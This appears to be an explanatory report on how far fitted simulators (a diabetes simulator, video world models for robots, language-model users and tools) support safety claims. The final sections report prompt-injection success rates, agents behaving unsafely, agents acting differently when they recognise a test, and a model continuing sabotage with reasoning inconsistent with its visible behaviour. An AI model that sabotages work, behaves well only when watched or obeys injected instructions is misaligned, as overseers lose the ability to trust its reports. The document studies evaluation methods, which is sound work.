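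A version that always used the unaltered study reached 44%, so the method did about as well as knowing in advance which study to trust. But its 45% is still far below 95%. Part of the shortfall must come from the trial's estimates, which are noisy for small groups of women and so differ from the true effects, but we can't tell how much. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method removes badly biased studies, but weak evidence that its intervals are reliable.

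*The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a trial can expose errors in an observational estimate but can't confirm, without further assumptions, that the errors are small for every kind of patient. The estimate might be badly wrong for a small group that the trial barely sampled. If that group makes up 2% of patients, a trial of 200 will include about four of them.

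The same result applies to the strength of a hidden cause. A trial at the first hospital would show that Γ, the limit used in sensitivity analysis, must be at least about 9. It could not rule out higher values, and the true value was 81.

Fawkes and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the error changes smoothly across kinds of patients, so that a few trial patients provide information about similar patients. This assumption is often reasonable, but it would fail if the error changed suddenly, as with a drug that is dangerous only below a certain level of kidney function. Even in simulations built to satisfy the assumption, their 95% intervals contained the true effect only about 79% of the time.

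A failed check also needs interpretation. Early analyses of the Women's Health Initiative's observational study suggested that hormone therapy protected against heart disease and stroke, while the trial found that it increased the risk. *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (Demirel, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to enrolment. Many women in the observational study had started hormones before they joined, and those who had suffered an early heart attack or stroke were less likely to be in the treated group. A gap between a trial and a log can also come from a hidden cause of treatment or from differences between their patients. In the last case, the log's estimate may be valid for its own population, and rejecting it would then be a mistake.

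### How far a passed check carries

Suppose a simulator ignores severity and predicts 72.5% survival with the drug and 60% without it. Its predictions agree with a trial at the first hospital, where half the patients are severely ill. At a third hospital, the drug has the same effect on each severity group as it did at the first, but 80% of patients are severely ill, and true survival is 59% with the drug and 42% without it. The simulator's predictions are too high there by 13.5 and 18 points.

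If both hospitals record severity, this is easy to correct by reweighting the trial's results to the new mix of patients. The correction fails if the hospitals differ in something nobody recorded, or if the treatment works differently, perhaps because nurses at one hospital respond faster to side effects. Dadgostari and Nazemi show that a simulator can be reused unchanged when every mechanism that affects the answer is the same in both places. Otherwise, someone has to re-estimate the mechanisms that differ, using data from the new place.

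*Transporting Trial Evidence Under Posterior Drift and Possible Hidden Confounding* (2026) offers a compromise for cases in which the effects may have shifted. It starts from the trial's effects and uses observational data to estimate how much the effects in the new population differ, while allowing for a hidden cause of limited strength. Applied to an HIV trial and a separate group of patients, this gave more cautious estimates than assuming that the trial's effects carried over exactly. The analyst still has to choose the limit on the hidden cause's strength.

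It is harder to show that a simulator is accurate for new treatments than for new patients. Laudy treats accuracy on one treatment as evidence about another only under an explicit assumption, which is more plausible for two doses of the same drug than for a drug and an operation. A trial of ordinary doses therefore gives little support to a learned policy that recommends doses well outside the tested range.

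Rejections can also go out of date. Cornish and colleagues' test assumes that the process does not change between logging and real use. Pulse failed the test on records of patients treated in Boston between 2001 and 2012, so a hospital with different patients today would have to rerun the test on its own records.

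## How well have fitted simulators predicted real outcomes?

A record of correct predictions can't prove a simulator right, but a simulator with such a record deserves more trust than one nobody has checked. How much more depends on which predictions people compared with real outcomes. A simulator can rank policies correctly, or match the average patient's outcome, and still be badly wrong about how often a policy does harm. It also depends on whether people recorded the predictions before seeing the outcomes, since choosing a simulator afterwards to match known results doesn't test its ability to predict them.

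### A simulator in place of animal trials

People with type 1 diabetes produce no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. If they take too little, their glucose rises and, over years, damages the eyes, kidneys and blood vessels. The most urgent danger is hypoglycaemia, a glucose level below 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L), which results from too much insulin. It quickly endangers the brain, which runs mainly on glucose and stores only a few minutes' supply. An artificial pancreas connects a glucose sensor to an insulin pump through a control algorithm, which is the policy that sets the dose.

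The universities of Virginia and Padova built a simulator, known as UVA/Padova, for testing such algorithms. It is mostly a mechanistic model. Cobelli, Renard and Kovatchev (2011), in *Artificial Pancreas*, describe each virtual patient as a set of 13 differential equations with 35 parameters. The equations follow a meal through the stomach and gut, insulin from under the skin into the blood, and glucose between the blood and the tissues. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, give the rate at which tissues take up glucose in response to insulin as

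$$U_{id}(t) = \frac{\bigl[V_{m0} + V_{mx}\,X(t)\,(1 + r_1\,\text{risk})\bigr]\,G_t(t)}{K_{m0} + G_t(t)}$$

Here $G_t$ is the amount of glucose in the tissues and $X$ is the delayed effect of insulin. The "risk" term is zero at normal glucose levels and grows as glucose falls. The other symbols are constants that differ between virtual patients.

The developers set the simulator's constants from experiments instead of routine records. *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments* (Visentin, 2016) reports that they used data from 204 healthy people, including glucose concentrations and estimates of how fast glucose entered and left the blood. The rate estimates matter because many combinations of inflow and outflow produce the same glucose curve. A model fitted only to a clinic's glucose and insulin readings could reproduce every curve and still be wrong about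 how much of the change came from the meal and how much from the insulin.

Reliable figures for people with diabetes did not exist when the first version came out, according to Dalla Man and colleagues, so the developers relied partly on guesswork. They kept the variation they had found among healthy adults and shifted the averages, for example by assuming that the body releases more glucose in diabetes. They then made virtual children by raising average insulin sensitivity, and virtual adolescents by lowering it. The result was 300 virtual patients, 100 in each age group.

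In January 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in testing control algorithms. That April, it allowed a human trial of an artificial pancreas based solely on simulated tests. Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, who built the simulator, stress in *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (2009) that good results in it do not guarantee good results in patients and that it can't replace clinical trials. Dalla Man and colleagues point out that the FDA's acceptance of both the 2008 version and its 2013 successor covered only a single meal.

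Human trials followed, and by 2011 Cobelli and colleagues could describe several successful ones, although glucose still rose well above normal after meals in every artificial-pancreas trial reported by then. These results suggest that simulation was a reasonable way to decide which algorithms were ready for supervised testing. They are weaker evidence that the simulator was accurate, because an algorithm can work well in people even if the simulator mispredicted how often their glucose would fall too low.

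### The right average with half the lows

Visentin made a more direct comparison, using 96 glucose curves from a trial in which 24 adults with type 1 diabetes each ate dinner and breakfast on two occasions. For each curve, Visentin gave all 100 virtual adults the same meal and insulin as the real patient, then kept the virtual adult whose glucose came closest to the real curve.

| | Real patients | 2008 version | 2013 version |
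|---|---|---|---|
| Mean glucose (mg/dL) | 156.9 | 155.9 | 157.3 |
| Time above 180 mg/dL | 33.9% | 32.7% | 33.4% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 4.0% | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| Area below 70 mg/dL (mg·h/dL) | 2.65 | 1.05 | 5.00 |
| Episodes of low glucose | 37 | 19 | 32 |

The area combines how far glucose fell below 70 with how long it stayed there. The 2008 version produced only about half as many low-glucose episodes as the patients had, although both versions look excellent on mean glucose and time spent with high glucose. Visentin also graded the simulated values with a method clinicians use to judge glucose sensors. In the low range, 59% of the 2008 version's values were clinically serious errors, compared with less than 1% in the normal and high ranges.

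Simulated glucose tended not to fall far enough in the 2008 version, probably because its equations lacked a "risk" term. This term represents the experimental finding that insulin's effect on the tissues grows once glucose falls below a threshold. The simulator, which the FDA had accepted for testing insulin algorithms, was least accurate at low glucose levels, where insulin is most dangerous.

The 2013 version came much closer to the real number of episodes, but its simulated episodes were too long and too deep. Its virtual patients spent about 50% more time below 70 mg/dL than real patients, and the area below that threshold was nearly double. Overestimating hypoglycaemia is better than underestimating it in a safety test, because it makes an algorithm look more dangerous than it is. However, the error is still too large to support a claim about how often, or for how long, patients would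 be hypoglycaemic.

The good averages in the table are also less impressive than they look, because Visentin chose each virtual adult after seeing the real curve, and one of 100 candidates will usually be close. The test was meant to show that a suitable virtual patient exists for each real one. Someone forecasting a new patient's response wouldn't know which virtual patient to pick. We also can't tell from the counts of low episodes in the 96 chosen matches how often all 100 virtual adults would have gone low. The missing lows in the 2008 version are stronger evidence, because they remained despite the selection.

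A proper forecast would have chosen a virtual adult that matched a patient's response to dinner, then used it to predict that patient's response to breakfast. Visentin found that no single virtual adult could match both meals for the same person, so the forecast would have been poor. The simulator assumed that the body responds to insulin the same way all day, but in real patients the response changes over the day.

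To fix this, Visentin used an experiment in which 20 patients ate identical meals at breakfast, lunch and dinner while researchers traced the glucose. On average, the patients were least sensitive to insulin at breakfast, though the difference was not statistically significant. Visentin sorted the patients into seven daily patterns, gave each virtual patient one of them, and simulated the same experiment. Glucose was higher after breakfast, as it was in the real patients. But the patterns came from those 20 patients, so much of this agreement followed from how the simulator was built. In *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal*, Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018) described the updated simulator as valid for a single day, whereas patients would wear an artificial pancreas for months or years.

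The developers did make one real forecast at low glucose. Dalla Man and colleagues describe an experiment that slowly lowered glucose to 50 mg/dL in 32 patients. They fitted a simpler model to the readings above 60 mg/dL and used it to predict the rest. They expected its predictions to be too low, because the model left out the body's defences against hypoglycaemia, and they were. They attributed the gap between predicted and measured glucose to those defences. That is plausible, but any other fault that made the predictions too low would also have added to the gap.

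The comparisons give fair support to claims about average glucose after one meal in adults like these 24. They don't support an upper limit on the rate of hypoglycaemia, and there is even less evidence for the virtual children.

The simulator is more useful for finding faults. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* lists situations that researchers can simulate but can't easily or ethically stage with patients, such as a sensor that stops sending data, a large calibration error or a meal that the patient forgot to announce. If an algorithm overdoses a virtual patient after a sensor failure, its developers have good reason to change it, even if the simulated glucose is only roughly right. An algorithm that caused many lows in the 2008 version would probably cause them in people too, but one that caused none could owe that result to the missing term.

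### Replaying one patient's day with a different dose

To estimate whether a smaller insulin dose would have prevented a patient's low blood glucose the previous night, an analyst can fit the simulator to that patient's record, change the dose and simulate the evening again. Unlike plain replay, this lets glucose respond to the new dose, but the simulated response is only as accurate as the fitted model.

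Visentin, Dalla Man and Cobelli (2016), in *One-Day Bayesian Cloning of Type 1 Diabetes Subjects*, developed a way to do the fitting. Visentin's thesis applies it to 47 patients, each of whom spent three 23-hour sessions in a clinic. The data consisted of glucose, insulin and the carbohydrate in each meal. Because many parameter values fit such data equally well, the method also uses knowledge of what is typical. It chooses the parameters $p$ that minimise

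$$[z - G(p)]^{\top}\Sigma_v^{-1}[z - G(p)] + [p - \mu_p]^{\top}\Sigma_p^{-1}[p - \mu_p]$$

The first part measures how far the model's glucose $G(p)$ is from the recorded glucose $z$, allowing for measurement error $\Sigma_v$. The second measures how far the parameters $p$ are from the population average $\mu_p$, given their usual spread $\Sigma_p$.

An example shows why the second part matters so much when the dose changes. Suppose a patient's glucose is 120 mg/dL before a meal and 200 three hours later, after 5 units of insulin. In one model, the meal adds 180 and each unit removes 20. In another, the meal adds 330 and each unit removes 50.

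| Dose | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 units (recorded) | 200 | 200 |
| 6 units | 180 | 150 |
| 8 units | 140 | 50 |

Both models fit the record perfectly, but for 8 units, one predicts a good result and the other a dangerous low. The fitting method would select whichever model was closer to the population average, so the prediction for 8 units would depend mainly on how other people respond to insulin. The models disagree much less for 6 units, which is a reason to trust such replays only for modest changes.

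Records of other days with different doses can distinguish between the two models, but only if the dose varied for reasons unrelated to what the patient ate. If a patient takes more insulin for larger meals but records the meals inaccurately, meal size becomes a hidden confounder. Insulin will then look less effective than it is, and the replay will make a larger dose look safer than it is.

Visentin reports that the fitted models described the 47 patients' glucose well once the absorption rate and insulin sensitivity could vary between meals. This shows that the equations are flexible enough to describe a recorded day, which is easier than predicting glucose on the same day with a different dose. The fitted parameters also resembled those of the population already in the simulator, partly because the fitting method penalises any departure from that population.

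The thesis also simulates a changed dose for one patient, who became hypoglycaemic after taking a unit of insulin for every 7 grams of carbohydrate. The matching virtual patient avoided hypoglycaemia with a unit for every 15 grams, less than half the insulin. The smaller dose would plausibly have prevented the real patient's low, but it is much less certain how high their glucose would have risen, because nobody gave them that dose.

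Testing such a prediction requires real results under the other treatment. *Validation of a virtual patient and virtual trials method* (Suhaimi, Le Compte and colleagues, 2011) used a hospital trial in which two matched groups received insulin under different protocols. With data like these, an analyst can build virtual patients from one group, run the other group's protocol on them, and compare the simulated results with the other group's real results. The comparison is fair only if the groups are alike and the analyst does not adjust the model after seeing the other group's results.

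A clinical trial can also test a finished policy without any simulator. EMJ's *Is AI Safe and Effective in T2D Insulin Titration?* describes a randomised trial of an AI system that adjusts insulin for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. On three wards between October 2021 and September 2022, either the system or senior physicians set each patient's doses for five days. The system was not inferior to the physicians on the main measure, the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The researchers called for further studies in particular groups of patients (quoted in AJMC, 2025). The trial directly supports a claim about patients' average results over five days on a specialist ward. Such a trial would be evidence for a simulator only if someone had used the simulator to predict the result beforehand.

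### Robots in generated video

A learned video simulator generates the camera images that should follow each of a robot's movements. A person or another model then scores the robot based on the video. The score can be wrong because the video is wrong or because the scorer misjudged it.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the simulator ranked eight policy versions correctly but underestimated every version's success rate. Google DeepMind's team ran 80 combinations of scene and instruction both in the simulator and on a real two-armed robot, and human raters marked each video as a success or a failure.

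The team then used an image-editing model to change the scenes by putting a coloured cloth in the background, adding a small or large soft toy, or adding an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. They set up matching scenes with real objects and ran five versions of the policy in them. For the best version, the simulator predicted that the toys would matter least, the background more and the unfamiliar object most. The real results largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.86, but the predicted success rates were again too low. With unfamiliar objects, all five versions did so badly that it was hard to rank them. The videos suggested that the robot sometimes failed because it favoured familiar objects. In one, it was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but reached for a more familiar banana.

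This is good evidence for ranking claims, including claims about which changes in a scene cause the most trouble. The simulated success rates are not reliable enough to use as they stand. Underestimating success isn't necessarily cautious, because a failed grasp may be harmless where a successful one would be dangerous. If a robot fails to pick up a knife in the simulator, the simulation can't show whether it would hurt someone while holding it.

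In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison. They trained a video model on DROID, a big collection of real robot recordings, and tested it against RoboArena, a leaderboard of real trials that use the same robot setup. They ran eight publicly available policies in the model, starting each 30-second run from the first images of a RoboArena trial, and produced 4,186 videos. The simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.989. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.970, which is close to perfect, since swapping two adjacent policies in a ranking of eight is enough to lower a perfect correlation to 0.976.

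GPT-4o, a language model that can interpret images, scored these videos from 0 to 5 for progress on the task. Jeon and colleagues preferred this to pass-or-fail scoring because objects in the generated video sometimes vanish, which would make even a good policy fail. They instructed GPT-4o to look for such glitches in the view from the robot's wrist and to give credit for progress made before them. Pass-or-fail scoring lowered the correlation between the rankings to 0.922.

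Partial credit is sensible when comparing policies, but it could hide danger. A progress score may be high even if the robot knocks over a glass while completing its task. Jeon and colleagues say that video models still struggle to keep objects consistent when a robot stays in contact with them. Contact is also when a robot is most likely to crush or break something.

Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to look like eight extreme places, including an operating room, a nuclear facility and an underwater station. They ran no real trials there. They compared the new scores with the original leaderboard, found a correlation of 0.970, and suggested that the method could be used to evaluate policies reliably and safely before deployment in such places. The correlation shows only that the policies kept roughly the same order when the scenery changed. It doesn't justify the suggestion,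 because a simulator that left out everything unusual about an underwater station would produce the same result.

In *PrimeSim*, Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) train a video simulator on 30,110 hours of demonstrations from 22 types of robot. They report a correlation of 0.99 between policies' success rates in PrimeSim and in LIBERO, a conventional physics simulator, which isn't by itself evidence about real robots. Comparing against another simulator lets researchers run as many trials as they like and know the reference rates precisely. But PrimeSim can differ from LIBERO, and LIBERO can differ from reality. If LIBERO's correlation with reality for some set of policies were 0.8, PrimeSim's could be from about 0.71 to 0.88. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that PrimeSim trails other models in fine-grained local calibration. They also use it to train policies, and a correlation measured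 on existing policies doesn't cover new ones that may have learned to exploit the simulator's errors.

### Unsafe behaviour that appeared on the real robot

Google DeepMind's team also used its simulator to look for danger directly. The team generated tabletop scenes, each paired with a request, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, discard the pairs that were too easy. Each remaining scene contained a hazard, such as a sharp knife or a full glass, and working out what was safe required both the image and the request. Each request also left some ambiguity. It might be to pick up "the bottle" when there were several and one was unsafe, or to put something on a counter where one of the possible spots was too close to a person.

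The team left out obviously dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because a filter could reject those before the robot moved. It wanted cases where the problem would appear only when the policy ran. The simulated runs revealed potentially unsafe behaviour, and the team reproduced examples of it on the real robot.

This is better evidence about safety than any of the correlations, because the real robot also behaved harmfully, and a confirmed case of harmful behaviour can refute a range claim. The search doesn't show how often unsafe behaviour would occur in ordinary use, because the team deliberately chose hazardous and confusing scenes. It also doesn't show how many dangers the simulator missed. To estimate that, the team would have to run the real robot in a sample of hazardous scenes where the simulated robot had behaved well, with soft or harmless stand-ins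 for the knives and people.

### What a correlation of 0.99 leaves out

Eight policies are a small sample, and they were not chosen at random. If they had been drawn at random from all the policies someone might want to test, a correlation of 0.989 would have a 95% interval of about 0.94 to 0.998, which is still high. But Google DeepMind tested versions of one policy, and Jeon and colleagues tested those that happened to be public. A policy that moves very differently could expose errors that none of the eight did.

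A high correlation also allows substantial errors. Real scores typically fall $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times their standard deviation from the best-fit line. With $r = 0.989$ this factor is about 0.15, so if the policies' real success rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the typical error is about 3 points, even after real results are used to correct any consistent bias. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the simulator will almost always correctly rank two policies whose real rates differ by 10 points, but it will misrank two that differ by 2 points about a third of the time. An error of 3 points is also more than three times the rate of any harm that occurs in fewer than 1% of runs.

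Another limit is that a rate claim requires scenes representative of the places where people will use the robot, and the shared starting images may not be. Starting the simulated and real trials from the same scenes is still good experimental design, because differences in the results then can't come from one set of scenes being easier.

The most serious problem is that common outcomes dominate an average. Suppose each of eight policies crushes the object it is holding in one run out of 100, and the simulator is perfect except that it shows a successful grasp in those runs. Every simulated success rate is one percentage point too high. The correlation between simulated and real success rates is still exactly 1, although the simulator never shows a crushed object. Adding more policies or runs would not reveal the error, because the error doesn't change the order of the policies or the gaps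 between their success rates.

The 2008 diabetes simulator matched patients' mean glucose to within 1 mg/dL but missed about half of their episodes of low glucose. Visentin discovered this by counting the episodes separately. A comparison meant to support a limit on robot harm would likewise have to count broken objects and struck people in both the simulator and the real world. Visentin could do this with 24 patients because mild hypoglycaemia is common, with 37 episodes in 96 glucose curves. Seizures and comas are far rarer, and 24 patients would probably have had none to compare.

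## Do AI agents act the same with simulated users and tools?

An AI agent that handles refunds needs a customer to talk to and an order system to change. In tests, developers often use a second language model to simulate the customer, and sometimes use a language model to simulate the order system too.

### Fitted to other people's text

A language model is a fitted simulator in a fairly literal sense. Its developers adjust its parameters, $\theta$, until it gives a high probability to each successive word in a huge collection of recorded text. To play a customer, it draws a reply from

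$$P_\theta(\text{reply} \mid \text{instructions, conversation so far})$$

The model plays the same role that $T$ did for a sepsis patient. The conversation is the state, the agent's latest message is the action, and the model's reply produces the next state. But most of the recorded text the model learned from comes from people who never dealt with the shop. Developers have usually also trained the model to be a helpful assistant, which is a very different role from an impatient customer.

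Training on recorded data can bring simulators closer to real users and tools. The survey of text world models by Li and colleagues describes a project that used 384,000 recorded conversations to train a model to write the human side. It also describes models trained on recorded transitions from text games. These models predicted the next state correctly about 99% of the time in highly structured games but did much worse on an open-ended shopping site.

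*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong et al., 2026) simulated nearly everything in a safety test. In one scenario, the agent processes building permits. A summary lists a building as having passed every inspection, but its fire inspection is still pending in the source records. A simulated user keeps pressing for the permit, and the agent eventually closes it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote most of the 1,072 scenarios by expanding human-written examples, built the simulated tools, played the user and was the main judge. On average, the 12 agents tested behaved unsafely in 47.1% of runs.

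If GPT-5.4 fails to detect some kind of danger, that danger may be missing from the scenarios, the user's behaviour and the verdicts. Jia and colleagues also used three other models as judges and had people check the verdicts, which can catch errors in judging. But *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) points out that judges can agree perfectly about an unrealistic conversation.

### Customers who are too easy to serve

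The largest comparison with real people used tau-bench, a set of 165 customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. The user receives instructions such as "return the air purifier". The agent talks to the user and updates a database, and a program checks whether the final state of the database is correct.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the United States play the customers, with three different people on each task. They then gave the same tasks to 31 language models acting as customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout, so differences in its success rate should come from the users.

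The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models simulating users, up to 77.8% of the time. A developer relying on the most lenient simulator would therefore see a failure rate of 22.2% instead of 36.4%, or about two fifths fewer failures.

This may be because simulated users write differently from people. One person returning an air purifier typed only a name and postcode when the agent asked for them, and needed eight turns to finish. When GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played the customer, it wrote full sentences, confirmed every detail and finished in three turns. The same differences appeared across the whole set of tasks.

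| Share of the user's messages | People | GPT-4o as the user |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest trying something else | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated users also gave the agent better reviews than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings of how human the agent seemed were 1.11 points higher, on a scale with only three levels, and its ratings of willingness to use the agent again were 0.83 points higher on a five-level scale. However, its judgments of whether the agent had completed the task were slightly stricter than people's.

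The 63.6% isn't a perfect standard either. People judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations the program marked as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in a third of those the program passed. Either verdict can be wrong. A customer can be satisfied and still have the wrong flight, and Caban cites an audit in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of a benchmark's airline tasks, presumably because the right answer was often to refuse and leave the database unchanged.

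Some of the impatience and confusion of real customers was probably missing from the human conversations too, because participants were acting out a stranger's problem and GPT-5 removed conversations it rated as poor role-play. In a trial of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher considered acceptable.

Individual simulators also differed in how well they matched people. Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty and measured the average gap between simulated and human success rates. The best simulator on this measure, GPT-4o, had a gap of 9.6 percentage points, compared with 8.1 points between two batches of people. GPT-4o was more polite than real customers, so a simulator can sound unlike them and still produce roughly the right success rates. Other simulators had gaps of up to 22 points, and a developer would need human results to know how large a simulator's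 gap was.

Making simulated users more realistic has proved difficult. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, it became less polite, but the gap between the agent's success rates with it and with real people grew from 18 to 29 points. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people gave the agent lower success rates than real people did, but a low success rate doesn't show that a simulated user is realistic. Zhou and colleagues attributed the low rates to the models' trouble following the instructions, and one model sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

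The study can't show whether tests with simulated users rank agents correctly, because real people talked to only one agent. It therefore doesn't check even a ranking, the weakest kind of safety claim, against real people.

### Which simulator, and which people?

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, changed only the model playing the user on tau-bench's 115 shopping tasks. The agent, GPT-4o, succeeded 67.0% of the time with Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 75.9% with the newer Sonnet 4.5. That gap of nearly nine points could easily be larger than the gap between two agents a developer wants to compare. Seshadri and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-4o did better with Sonnet 4.5 partly because Sonnet 4.5 had seen the tasks in training.

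They also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, usually about 40 for each group they compared, and gave each person four tasks from a set of 18. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of simulated success, from 0% to 100%, and measured the average gap as

$$\sum_i w_i\,\bigl|s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}}\bigr|$$

where $s_i$ is the success rate at level $i$ and $w_i$ is the share of human conversations at that level.

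| User | Agent succeeded | Average gap | Right action, wrong details | Unneeded action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 50% (by design) | – | 32.2% | 5.6% |
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points | 25.2% | 9.5% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points | 39.0% | 10.7% |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points | 33.3% | 7.9% |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points | 38.5% | 7.8% |
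| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points | 33.8% | 10.8% |

The last two columns give the share of conversations with at least one error of that kind.

The agent's average success rate with simulated users almost exactly matched its rate with speakers of Standard American English, but only because the simulation underestimated success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. On tasks where the agent always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

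Some of this pattern is probably luck. Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs each, and a task with a true success rate of 20% has a one-in-three chance of failing all five. This luck can't explain the differences between groups of people, because all the groups drew from the same 18 tasks. The difference between the two American groups remained after adjusting for age, education and experience with AI. Dialect may not be the whole cause, because the study recruited only white speakers of one dialect and Black speakers of the other. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

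The last column of the table matters most for safety. The agent took actions that the task didn't require more often with every group of people than with simulated users. In a shop, such an action might be an unwanted return, but an agent with access to a bank account could do more damage.

Simulated users also gave a misleading picture of why conversations failed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with human users. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but 24.5% of the human ones, and they blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the human failures. Some of those users had probably misread the study's instructions, a mistake that customers with their own orders wouldn't make. But real customers do misremember things, and an agent needs to cope with that.

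### The right reply and the wrong database

A model that simulates a tool has to keep track of what each call changes, as well as give a plausible reply. If an agent sells shares in a fund, the simulator should confirm the sale, reduce the holding and add an entry to the transaction log. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this, using 400 tool calls from 167 artificial environments. Each environment was a working program, so the researchers could run it to get the right answer.

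Seven models each received the current state, the tool call and the tool's code, and had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the state. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched exactly.

| Model | State right, no change needed | State right, change needed | Reply right, change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 100% | 23.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 22.7% | 75.7% |
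| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 22.7% | 72.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 99% | 22.7% | 21.3% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 21.3% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 17.3% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 10.0% | 68.7% |

The low reply scores for Claude and MiniMax are largely due to formatting, but the low state scores are more serious. When a call should have changed one item, the models got the state right 36% to 72% of the time. When it should have changed five, no model got it right more than 4% of the time. Accuracy was somewhat higher for certain larger updates, mostly those that repeated the same simple change many times.

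Models often missed side effects, such as the log entry in the fund example. When a call required at least three changes, four of the models still gave exactly the right reply in 50% to 64% of the cases where they predicted the wrong state. An agent reading that reply would see no sign of a problem. A test that scored the agent by the final state could then count the simulator's mistake against the agent or miss real damage.

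Exact matching understates how good the simulators are for many purposes. Some changes included the time at which the program ran, which a model can't predict, and a timestamp that is a second off rarely matters to a safety test. The models also answered without extended reasoning, which probably lowered their scores. In other ways the test was easier than real use. Developers who use a language model to simulate a tool often have no code to show it, and every prediction here started from a correct state, so earlier mistakes couldn't build up.

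When a tool's code exists, the obvious solution is to run it instead of emulating it. Tau-bench runs its database code and uses a language model only to simulate the user. Emulation is more useful for tools that nobody has built yet or that would take too long to set up safely.

### Do realistic tools reveal more danger?

ToolEmu, released in 2023, was the first well-known safety test to emulate tools in this way. It used GPT-4 to simulate 311 tools across 144 test cases (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*). A test took about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours in a real isolated system. Even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time.

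Human reviewers confirmed 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu flagged as real risks. If that share held for the safest agent, its failure rate would fall to about 16%. The other 31.2% is the share of flagged failures that were false alarms. The taxonomy calls this a false-positive rate, but that term normally means the share of safe runs that are flagged. Reviewing flagged failures also doesn't show how many dangerous runs ToolEmu missed.

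The taxonomy also concludes that evaluations in more realistic environments find more unsafe behaviour. Its main example compares ToolEmu's 23.9% with the results of OpenAgentSafety, which gives agents real tools inside isolated containers and found unsafe behaviour in 50% to 86% of tasks where safety was at stake.

ToolEmu and OpenAgentSafety used different tasks, models, tools and scoring methods. ToolEmu's figure is also for its safest agent, while OpenAgentSafety's is a range. Simulated tools don't always produce low rates, since several agents exceeded 70% in the tests by Jia and colleagues.

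The taxonomy contains a somewhat better comparison, of the same 12 models on two tests of prompt injection. These attacks hide instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. In AgentDojo, which the taxonomy classes as more realistic, the attacks succeeded between 40% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. In InjecAgent, they never succeeded against ten of the models, and succeeded 2% of the time against one and 42% against the other. But the tasks and attacks also differed between the tests. To isolate the effect of realism, researchers would have to run the same agents on the same tasks with emulated and real tools, and score both the same way.

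### When the agent recognises the test

An AI agent might behave differently if it recognises that its users and tools are simulated. Suppose an agent causes harm in 10% of real tasks of some kind. If it recognises 80% of the simulated versions as tests and causes no harm in those, it will cause harm in only 2% of test runs. Even a simulator that predicted every consequence correctly would have this problem if some detail revealed that it was a simulation.

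The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tried to remove such details. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built test runs that the tested models couldn't reliably tell from real deployment data. Checking whether models can tell the difference is more convincing than relying on a tester's own impression of realism, but the result applies only to those models and scenarios. The study also lists models' recognition of tests among its limitations. In an earlier account of the work, UK AISI reported that three Anthropic models had not sabotaged safety research, but warned that a sophisticated model might sabotage it only when confident of success.

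Researchers can check what a model writes for signs that it recognises a test, but finding none is weak evidence that it hasn't. In later tests, UK AISI gave models transcripts in which sabotage was already under way. When Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning was inconsistent with its visible behaviour in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for two other Anthropic models. UK AISI again named recognition of tests as an important limitation.

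An agent can also mistake the real world for a test. Anthropic reported four incidents in 2026 in which its model Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. An agent that attacks a target because it believes the target is fake may look more dangerous in a test than it would be in ordinary use, so recognizing a test can bias the result in either direction.

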